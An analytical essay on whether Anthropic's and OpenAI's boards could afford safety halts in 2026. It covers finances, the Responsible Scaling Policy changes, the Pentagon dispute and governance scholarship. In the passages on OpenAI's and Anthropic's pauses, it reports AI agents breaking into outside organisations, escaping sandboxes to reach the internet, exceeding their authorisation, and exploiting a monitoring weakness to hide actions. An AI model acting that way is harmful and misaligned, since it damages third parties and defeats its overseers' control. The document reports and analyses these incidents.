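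A safety halt would therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue but not its largest bills. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and the listing and private placement raised about $105 billion more. In October its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). To estimate roughly how long a halt Anthropic could afford, the table projects its finances to the end of 2030 in two cases. In the first, a long halt stops revenue from growing. In the second, customers also leave and revenue falls by half.

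| | Revenue stays at $81bn a year | Revenue falls to $40.5bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cash after the listing | $237bn | $237bn |
| Revenue over four years | $324bn | $162bn |
| Computing payments due by 2030 | $450bn | $450bn |
| Left to cover salaries and all other costs | $111bn | –$51bn |

The calculation leaves out new fundraising, interest and anything Anthropic earned or spent between June and the listing. Anthropic might also renegotiate contracts or rent out capacity it didn't need. Even so, losing a quarter's revenue, about $20 billion, would use up less than a tenth of the company's cash, while a halt that drove away half its customers for several years could bankrupt it.

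The directors could therefore accept a delay of several months, provided that customers come back afterwards. An open-ended delay would be much harder to accept, and it will get harder each time Anthropic signs another contract that assumes rapid growth. The board can protect its freedom to stop by refusing some of these contracts, or by paying more for the right to cancel them. These seemingly commercial decisions help determine which safety decisions the board can afford later.

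Investors also have influence that does not depend on votes. The founders can win any general stockholder vote, but they cannot make anyone buy new shares or lend to the company. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so many cautious lenders already avoid them. If a long halt pushed the share price down, Anthropic would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount, which would further dilute every existing owner, including employees.

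A halt could also affect lenders to Anthropic's suppliers. Some of the companies building data centres for Anthropic depend on borrowed money, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that if their financing became scarce or more expensive, capacity it had contracted for "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Lenders who saw a major customer stop selling new models might ask for stricter terms, and Anthropic could then struggle to resume at its old pace.

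The research that Anthropic might most need to slow is also central to its business plan. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic plans to have AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If the board stopped this research because it had become too dangerous, it would also undermine the growth Anthropic is counting on to pay its bills.

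### Warnings to investors

Anthropic disclosed that its governance could hurt shareholders. The Straits Times quotes the filing as saying that decisions under the structure may conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests", and they may reduce the value of Class A stock. The company might delay or abandon business opportunities to serve its public benefit purpose. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, also reports a warning that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. The structure could also discourage a takeover that shareholders would welcome. Protos quotes a warning that Class A buyers cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

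These statements make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that Anthropic had promised to put returns first. They are weaker evidence of what the company will do, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves if one comes true. OpenAI's early investors signed much blunter warnings in 2019, and many of them still wanted Altman back when their money was in danger.

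Anthropic cited one example of income it had already given up. It chose not to build image and video generators, which it called "commercially attractive", so it could use its computing power for research and safety. The example is real but fairly mild, since a company short of chips also has commercial reasons to focus on its best products. thezvi thought the prospectus overall played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to accept "real costs for safety". A document written to sell shares would probably do that whatever the company's leaders intended.

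### Does founder control protect the mission?

Anthropic's case for the founder share rests on its founders' record and on what shareholders might otherwise do. Investors who bought at $83 have no obligation to care about the mission. In an ordinary listed company, they could elect new directors after a costly safety decision or accept a high bid from a buyer with no interest in safety. The founder share makes both very difficult. Anthropic describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020, have stayed together since, and have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. No single founder can direct the Class F vote, so power is more widely spread than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk kept control after the listing in June.

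This is a good argument against shareholder control, but it does not justify supervising the founders so little. Each founder owns stock worth about $20 billion at the offering price and would lose about $2 billion on paper if the price fell 10%. Their charitable pledges only partly remove this financial interest. Only the trustees are supposed to judge safety decisions without such an interest, and they cannot be sure of a majority on the board.

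Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubted that the founders' sincerity would be enough. She told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". She also worried about an "echo chamber" in Silicon Valley, where people believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask how anyone would measure that. If she is right, a founder could release a dangerous model in the sincere belief that the world was safer with Anthropic in the lead. Protection from shareholders would not correct that mistake, but a stronger Trust might.

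A stronger Trust would also carry dangers. An academic paper on people appointed to guard a company's mission, covered by Fortune (2026), argues that OpenAI's directors harmed both the investors and the mission when they dismissed Altman in 2023. Its evidence is that safety-minded directors and researchers have since left. On this view, Anthropic may be wise to make it hard for outsiders to act against the founders. But OpenAI's board failed partly because it was badly prepared, which makes its failure a weak reason to leave a better-prepared board without the votes to act.

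OpenAI's present structure is stricter on paper. Its nonprofit appoints every director, and the directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, whereas Anthropic's prospectus describes the usual duty to balance those interests against others. The advantage of Anthropic's Trust is that its Class T share pays nothing however well the company does, while OpenAI's nonprofit owns a stake worth well over $100 billion and would lose a lot of money from a long halt.

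Being listed may help, independently of the founders and the Trust, by making more information public. Gadinis expects Anthropic to release much more, because securities law requires it and investors will keep asking questions. Shareholders will mostly ask about money, but they may also ask about a dangerous model or a dispute between the Trust and the founders, since either could affect the share price. The trustees may learn something from the answers too.

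## Safety decisions of 2026 that cost money or gave way to it

In 2026, the year Anthropic listed, Anthropic and OpenAI both made safety decisions with money at stake. Anthropic withdrew a pledge to stop work if its safeguards were not ready, and refused a Pentagon demand. OpenAI twice paused some of its training and held back a finished model. The table compares these decisions by who made them, what they cost, how long they lasted and whether competitors could profit from them.

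| Decision | Who decided | Known cost | Duration | Could rivals profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause alone (February) | Management, with the board's approval | None, since it removed a possible future cost | No end date | No, it helps Anthropic keep up with them |
| Anthropic keeps two limits on military use (February) | The chief executive, at least in public | A $200m contract and, by its own account, billions in lost business | Since March, with no end date | Yes, defence customers need another supplier |
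| OpenAI pauses training (summer) | Not disclosed | "Great cost", but no total | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Briefly |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments (summer) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Several weeks | Briefly |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 11 days | Briefly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Not disclosed | Lost sales of a better model | No end date | Yes |

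### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, sets out how the company handles the risk of its models causing a catastrophe. Under the original policy, if a model became dangerous in a certain way, for example by helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop even if other developers did not.

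Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it will maintain whatever its competitors do, and separately recommends stronger ones for the whole industry. For instance, it no longer promises unilaterally to secure its models against theft by foreign states. Anthropic kept every safeguard already in use. It also added a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain why it went ahead with its models.

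Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, it would have clear evidence to show governments and competitors, but the tests proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter either, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Meanwhile, the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. One company may also be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later models. For example, the research institute RAND considers the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

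Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped while others continued, dangerous models would arrive anyway, less careful companies would lead the field, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also thought the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

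The first version of the old pledge let Anthropic loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a catastrophe. The second extended this exception to cover any developer about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Readers disputed how firm the promise had been. In the comments on the forum LessWrong, one quoted an earlier account of such policies, which promised to delay development "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this meant only when other labs were delaying too.

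Williams and Freund's first reaction was rather negative. They argued that a company that broke a public pledge to pause would face scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas one that admitted an unacceptable risk in a report and justified going ahead anyway would draw much less attention. They feared that other labs, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They also pointed out that if regulation is the only way to make every lab stop, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

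They later came to a more positive view. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot, so they preferred that it drop the pledge openly. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. If well-informed observers didn't expect a pause, the pledge offered less protection than its wording suggested.

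It is hard to say how far money influenced the decision. Anthropic says it wants to stay at the frontier for the sake of safety, but staying there also brings in its revenue, so either motive would lead to the same policy. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum of staff or spending for its safety goals, or promised to get the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither promise would have let a competitor get far ahead, so the argument about competition does not explain why Anthropic left them out. It may have wanted to keep its options open.

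Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust's appointees did not yet have a majority on the board in February. A pause would have worried the investors in that winter's funding round and employee share sale, although no public evidence connects the new policy with either deal.

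The new policy requires both Anthropic's board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if the company wants to go ahead partly because competitors' models already pose much the same danger.

### Two limits on military use

That same month, Anthropic refused to give up two other commitments, and this time it lost business. The Pentagon had begun using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with the company that July. Anthropic was willing to do military work. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera, Claude ran in classified systems, and American forces reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

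In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. This account comes from a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted access. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he argued that current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons but accepted that operational decisions belonged to the military.

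Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded in March by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label traditionally reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. This bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, and the Pentagon has been removing Claude from its own systems. The designation does not stop other federal agencies from buying Claude.

The $200 million contract was fairly small. Even if the Pentagon had paid it all in one year, it would have been about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was $4.6 billion according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi. The designation has cost much more. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars, though the company is suing over the designation and so has some reason to stress the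 harm. A loss of $5 billion a year would equal about 6% of Anthropic's sales at their October rate.

Competitors could benefit directly, because a contractor that used Claude for defence work has to find another model and may then decide it is simpler to use that model for everything. Anthropic may also have won customers and recruits who admired its refusal, and an estimate of lost business would leave them out.

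Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

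This reasoning could apply to any lab that sells to the Pentagon and builds limits into its models. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, objecting that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign suppliers into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". If the ruling stands, other labs will know that they could lose their defence business too if they set similar limits.

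By 20 November the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case, so the designation remained in force. On 18 November, on the eve of Anthropic's listing, the government had asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

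### OpenAI pauses its training twice

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, and later let this work resume one project at a time.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a longer interruption on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold and did not start until 28 August. The reasons included the break-in and early evidence that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause or whether the nonprofit's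 safety committee, which can halt releases, was involved.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The higher figure is about 0.2% of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on its employees' shares that summer. The pause probably cost more than the investigation, but smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued, so OpenAI could still use many of its chips.

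Monitoring may prove more expensive in the long run. OpenAI now uses other AI systems to watch its capable models whenever they use tools in training and evaluation. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference (running the models) that it monitors. Outsiders would notice if OpenAI ended an announced pause early, but it could later cut back on monitoring to save money without their noticing.

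The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as admitting that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software.

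OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It now bars internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

The second pause was more than symbolic, because the search found real defects. But OpenAI itself judged when its systems were safe enough to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published further findings on 22 October from a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

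Competitors do not seem to have gained much from the first pause, since a two-week delay matters little if a company's next model is good enough. OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest run started. thezvi thought Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, and called Astra impressive.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Holding back a finished model gives up sales almost at once, whereas a pause in training delays future products. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation.

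OpenAI limited its losses by releasing the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at about the same time and continuing to sell GPT-6 Astra. It gave up only what customers would have paid for the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra, which outsiders cannot estimate well.

Anthropic was well placed to benefit from OpenAI's decision. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and thezvi later called that model clearly the best available, at least until OpenAI brought out version 6.2 of Astra and Sol. He expected Anthropic to report an impressive fourth quarter. Opus 5.5 might have beaten GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's decision contributed to Anthropic's success.

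OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to withhold the model. Businesses give AI agents access to their files and accounts, and few would want one that exceeds its instructions. The company was already reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Another break-in by a newly released model could have led to lawsuits and stricter regulation.

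OpenAI's plan to list its shares, which it has since postponed, gave management reasons both to release the model and to shelve it. A better flagship model would have helped attract buyers for the shares, and a listing could have released Amazon's conditional $35 billion. But a company has to describe serious risks in its prospectus, and a second hack in the middle of the sale could have ruined the sale. Either concern for safety or concern for the share price could have led OpenAI to shelve the model.

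### Anthropic's pause and the call for a collective slowdown

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise). It described these steps in a post on 31 August.

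In the same quarter as the pause, Anthropic's revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion, which thezvi considered slow by the company's standards. He attributed this mainly to competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of several Claude models. OpenAI had also cut back its training that summer, so neither company's pause gave the other a clear chance to pull ahead. Google and Meta could have used those weeks to catch up.

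On 12 September Amodei proposed that labs slow down together. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for outside evaluators inside every lab, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman endorsed the idea and promised that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators too. In their July letter, the employees had asked only for the means to carry out such a slowdown.

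Progress on the rest depends on people who are less keen. Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Amodei has also called for regulation of every American frontier lab, but as CNA notes, the Trump administration has favoured growth.

Letting evaluators work in its offices costs a lab far less than slowing development and gives competitors almost no advantage. It could still be valuable, because the lab would find it harder to hide a dangerous result from the evaluators.

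A company near the front takes little commercial risk by asking for a collective slowdown. It keeps its position if everyone agrees and carries on as before if nobody does. Amodei may well be right that Anthropic would achieve little by slowing down alone, and nothing suggests he is insincere. But the essay doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a large loss for safety.

### The promise on listing day

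Amodei made a stronger promise when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. In a message reported by Hindustan Times, he wrote that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." In his view, the listing made this easier by strengthening Anthropic's finances.

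Taken literally, the message is a stronger commitment than the pledge Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, because it has no time limit and no exception for what competitors do. The position in the prospectus was different. In thezvi's interpretation, Anthropic will admit evaluators unilaterally, but thinks the rest of Amodei's plan is of no use unless it applies across the industry.

Both positions can be true if they concern different decisions. Anthropic could spend an extra month or two testing each new model, whatever its competitors did, and still decline to slow its research unless they slowed theirs. The positions conflict if Anthropic has a model that would take a year or more to make safe. Amodei's message would then require the company to wait while others overtook it, but the reasoning thezvi finds in the prospectus would favour waiting only if the other labs waited too.

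In such a case the prospectus is probably the better guide to what Anthropic would do. Lawyers check a prospectus because investors can sue over misleading statements in it, whereas American courts seldom hold a company to a general statement of resolve. The prospectus also agrees with version 3.0 of the scaling policy. Still, Amodei's promise has some force, because employees and journalists will quote it back to him if Anthropic rushes a model's release.

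Anthropic lost business earlier in the year by refusing the Pentagon, which is fairly good evidence that it resists political pressure. The evidence on business pressure is less favourable. In February the company withdrew its pledge to pause because it did not want to fall behind its competitors, and it also cited the political climate.

Investors showed little sign of alarm on the first day. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price. Buyers may not have believed the promise, or may have expected it to cost little. The price moved for many other reasons that day, so it is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to an actual halt.

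### Why none of these decisions put a company's survival at risk

OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they will lose some money for safety. OpenAI interrupted important research and gave up sales of a better model. Anthropic lost business with the Pentagon and its contractors because it refused to delete two restrictions from a contract. That refusal is the best evidence of the year, because Anthropic could have reversed it at any time and avoided the loss.

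But the known losses were small compared with Anthropic's cash reserves and the money investors had committed to OpenAI in March. OpenAI's pauses also ended within weeks, before customers had much reason to leave.

The dispute with the Pentagon could have done Anthropic far more harm. Its main cloud suppliers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, are also defence contractors. If the government had forbidden its contractors to do any business with Anthropic, the company might have lost the chips it needs to train models and serve customers. The designation upheld in September covers only contractors' work for the Pentagon, but Amodei could not have been sure in February that it would go no further, so he may have accepted a greater risk than the eventual losses suggest. The decision would count as a mission override only if the directors had understood that risk and chosen to accept it, and their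 deliberations are not public.

OpenAI would have put its survival at risk if it had instead withdrawn the Astra model already on sale, with no return date, after finding that the model could not be trusted to stay within its instructions. Customers would have moved to Anthropic or Google within days. OpenAI would still have had to pay for its data centres, and new investors might have waited to see whether the product came back.

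There is also no public evidence that directors or trustees had to force any of these decisions on a chief executive. Amodei led the refusal to the Pentagon, and Altman publicly agreed that the industry needed to slow down. As far as is publicly known, no board in 2026 faced the combined opposition of chief executive, staff and main investor that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023.

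## Should a board put the mission ahead of financial stability?

No frontier lab's board has yet put the mission ahead of financial stability and carried the decision through, so nobody can judge such a decision by its results. The debate over whether a board should try draws mostly on OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, general ideas about companies and public harm, and a dispute over the sale of ice cream in Israel. Much of the disagreement is practical. People differ over how sure directors can be that they are right, and over where a lab's researchers and customers would go if it stopped.

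### OpenAI's old and new directors disagree

Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman, published *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's unusual structure, but now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI, it would have been OpenAI. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they stood by the dismissal and saw Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs. TIME (2024) quotes their prediction that without outside oversight, even well-meant self-regulation "will end up unenforceable".

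Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied for the new board a few days later, in an article quoted by readers under the blog post *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*. They cited WilmerHale's finding that product safety concerns had not led to Altman's dismissal. They wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had settled, but agreed that AI needs effective regulation.

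Their reply defends Altman's fitness for the job but barely addresses the claim that a board cannot resist financial pressure. As one reader pointed out, Altman's openness with his new directors is weak evidence of how he treated the old ones, because a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has every reason to be open with the new board. Toner and McCauley's evidence is also thin, since one failed attempt by a badly prepared board cannot show that self-governance never works.

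Since both sides wanted regulation, the harder problem is what directors should do before governments act.

### Arguments for an override

Directors who put the mission first can argue that they are doing what the company exists to do. The mission is the only legal purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit, and OpenAI's early investors agreed in writing that it came before their returns. Investors who lost money because the board kept to those terms would have got what they agreed to. Anthropic's directors have a weaker defence, because the law requires them to balance the mission against stockholders' interests.

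However, a legal purpose leaves directors free to choose how to pursue it, and keeping the company solvent may be the best way. A warning to investors may also work only once. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) draws lessons for AI companies from OpenAI's crisis. Matteo Gatti reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, and explains one lesson, that a company that really ruled out profit would attract much less capital than one that stayed vague. OpenAI's experience fits this, since new investors made their money conditional on a different structure within a year of the crisis.

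A second argument is that shareholders don't bear most of the harm a lab could do. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is only $10 billion, even if the disaster destroys the company and all its value goes to the victims. Directors who served only the shareholders would approve the release because it makes them $10 billion richer on average, even though it leaves everyone else $90 billion poorer.

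This shows that somebody ought to stop the release, but not that the directors should. Societies usually deal with such harms through laws, taxes and compulsory insurance, which elected governments control. Nobody outside the company chose the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trustees. But this objection is weaker where the law is missing or slow. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, cites the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that regulation never catches every harm and that a company can often avoid a harm more cheaply than anyone can repair it afterwards. In their example, leaving coal unburnt is more efficient than cleaning the air later.

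One argument for putting the mission first is that some harms cannot be repaired. A lab that stops and later finds it was too cautious can start again, though with less money and behind its rivals, but a lab that carries on and loses control of a dangerous system may not get a second chance. Board Agenda reports Tallarita's warning that once an AI has become uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". On this argument, directors should act while the evidence is still incomplete.

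But a company's collapse is also hard to reverse. Once several hundred researchers have taken jobs elsewhere, the board cannot call them back if it changes its mind. Irreversibility is therefore a much clearer reason for a pause the company can survive than for a decision that may destroy it. Stopping also does not prevent an irreversible disaster if another lab goes on to cause it.

The last argument is deterrence. If executives know that the directors will always give way when a lot of money is at stake, they can treat the board's approval as a formality. They will sign contracts that leave no room for delay, so the next safety objection will cost even more. An occasional expensive refusal would teach them to consult the board before signing such contracts.

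A refusal that fails weakens the board's authority. In November 2023 OpenAI's executives, staff and investors learned that together they could reverse the board's firing of Sam Altman within five days. A board can also build authority through smaller decisions, such as the two delays OpenAI's safety committee requested, because they get managers used to waiting for its answer.

### Arguments for protecting the company

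Money pays for the computing power and staff that safety research needs. Researchers who study how advanced models deceive people or escape their controls need access to such models, and a bankrupt lab cannot train any. A board that ruins its company for the sake of safety may end some of the world's best-funded safety work.

Directors cannot take for granted that the company will spend its revenue on safety. *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* claims that after Altman's return, OpenAI denied promised resources to its superalignment team and drove most of the team out. The team studied how to control AI more capable than people. Safety researchers who lose their jobs can also continue their work elsewhere, though probably with weaker models. Before a board assumes that revenue helps safety research, it should find out how much of the revenue goes there.

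A frontier lab also has influence that a smaller one lacks. Governments consult it, and competitors copy its practices, as many did with Anthropic's scaling policy. If the most careful lab drops out, its rivals may have less reason to be careful. This is a serious argument, but a dangerous one, because it always gives directors a reason to stay at the frontier, however many compromises they have already made. They could follow it until their lab was no different from the others.

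Directors could guard against this by writing down in advance what evidence would convince them that their influence had failed. One warning sign would be the lab lowering its standards to match its competitors'. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that American labs have made their models more cautious about dangerous questions, but that open Chinese models will probably answer anything. She wondered whether the American labs would then "rethink some of those guardrails".

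Staff, investors and customers have also relied on the company to continue. Employees have moved countries, bought homes and turned down other jobs. Customers have built products on the lab's models. Professional investors can spread their money over many companies and have lawyers to explain the risks, so the written warnings are a fairly good answer to their complaint. Employees are more vulnerable, because their salary and most of their savings may depend on one firm.

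That is a good reason to reduce the harm to employees, for example by setting aside money for severance pay or giving immigrants time to find a new sponsor. But it is a poor reason to give employees a veto, because if a release endangers the public, many of the people at risk own no shares and never agreed to the risk.

### Directors who answer to few people

The most developed academic case against an override is *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter (2026). They study companies that raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up for a mission. They call these people guardians and describe them as "agents without principals" because nobody outside the group can hold them to account.

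Most critics expect such guardians to do too little, since they depend on founders, investors and staff who want the money. Fried and Reiter cite a forthcoming article by Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir, who consider the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic". Fried and Reiter accept that danger but think guardians may also do too much. In the worst case, guardians hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

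The first example is Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream company. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a separate board with independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors were to protect the brand and its social mission, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. The two sides settled their differences in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They considered those sales inconsistent with the social mission.

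The announcement set off counterboycotts and lawsuits, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. During the dispute Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. If the directors had not made the announcement, they could probably have kept some say over those sales through future renewals.

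Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, and several researchers with a reputation for caution, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to found competitors. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under ordinary directors who answered to people with money at stake.

This comparison calls for caution because, as the paper acknowledges, it counts only two companies whose guardians were fully protected from investors. Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes the paper covers. The claim that OpenAI became less safe rests largely on later departures, which had several possible causes. Murati had wanted Altman back, so her departure in 2024 is an awkward example of harm done by his dismissal. Sutskever founded a company devoted to safe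 AI, and his work there may serve the mission as well as his old job did.

Both cases also fit another explanation, that the guardians had too little power for what they tried to do. Unilever could bypass the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's because it controlled the business. At OpenAI, the staff and Microsoft could rebuild the business elsewhere. More power would have made both boards harder to defeat, but it would also have made their mistakes more damaging, which is the risk that worries Fried and Reiter.

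OpenAI's directors were at least willing to reconsider. Marcus argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that they gave up their seats so that the company would survive, because they had seen no danger grave enough to justify ending it. On that reading, they did weigh the consequences, although they should have done so before they acted.

Fried and Reiter prefer guardians whom stockholders can remove with a "kill switch", their name for the failsafe in Anthropic's original design. They expect investors to use it only when the guardians are being unreasonable, and not when humanity is in real danger. But this assumes that investors would recognise the danger as early as the guardians do, in which case the company would hardly need guardians. Fried and Reiter note that even at OpenAI, other stockholders have some recourse, because holders of two-thirds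 of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in a 12-month period.

The paper argues only that regulators should plan for the possibility that guardians will do too much as well as too little. It does not claim that society would be better off without guardians at OpenAI.

### A model of what happens after a lab stops

The main objection to an override is that a collapse may just move the same people to a less careful owner, as Microsoft's job offer threatened to do in 2023. Tallarita observed that Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. In Gatti's summary, however tightly a company binds itself, others can hire its talent and use it "free from these constraints". Fried and Reiter add that if only one or two labs have guardians, competitors will rush to take any profitable business those labs give up.

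A simple model shows when this defeats the case for stopping. It uses four quantities:

- D is the harm avoided if the lab stops and nobody takes over its work.
- r is the share of the work that moves elsewhere.
- q is the new owner's riskiness relative to the lab's. A value of 1 means equally risky, and 1.2 means 20% riskier.
- S is the value of the safety work lost when the lab stops.

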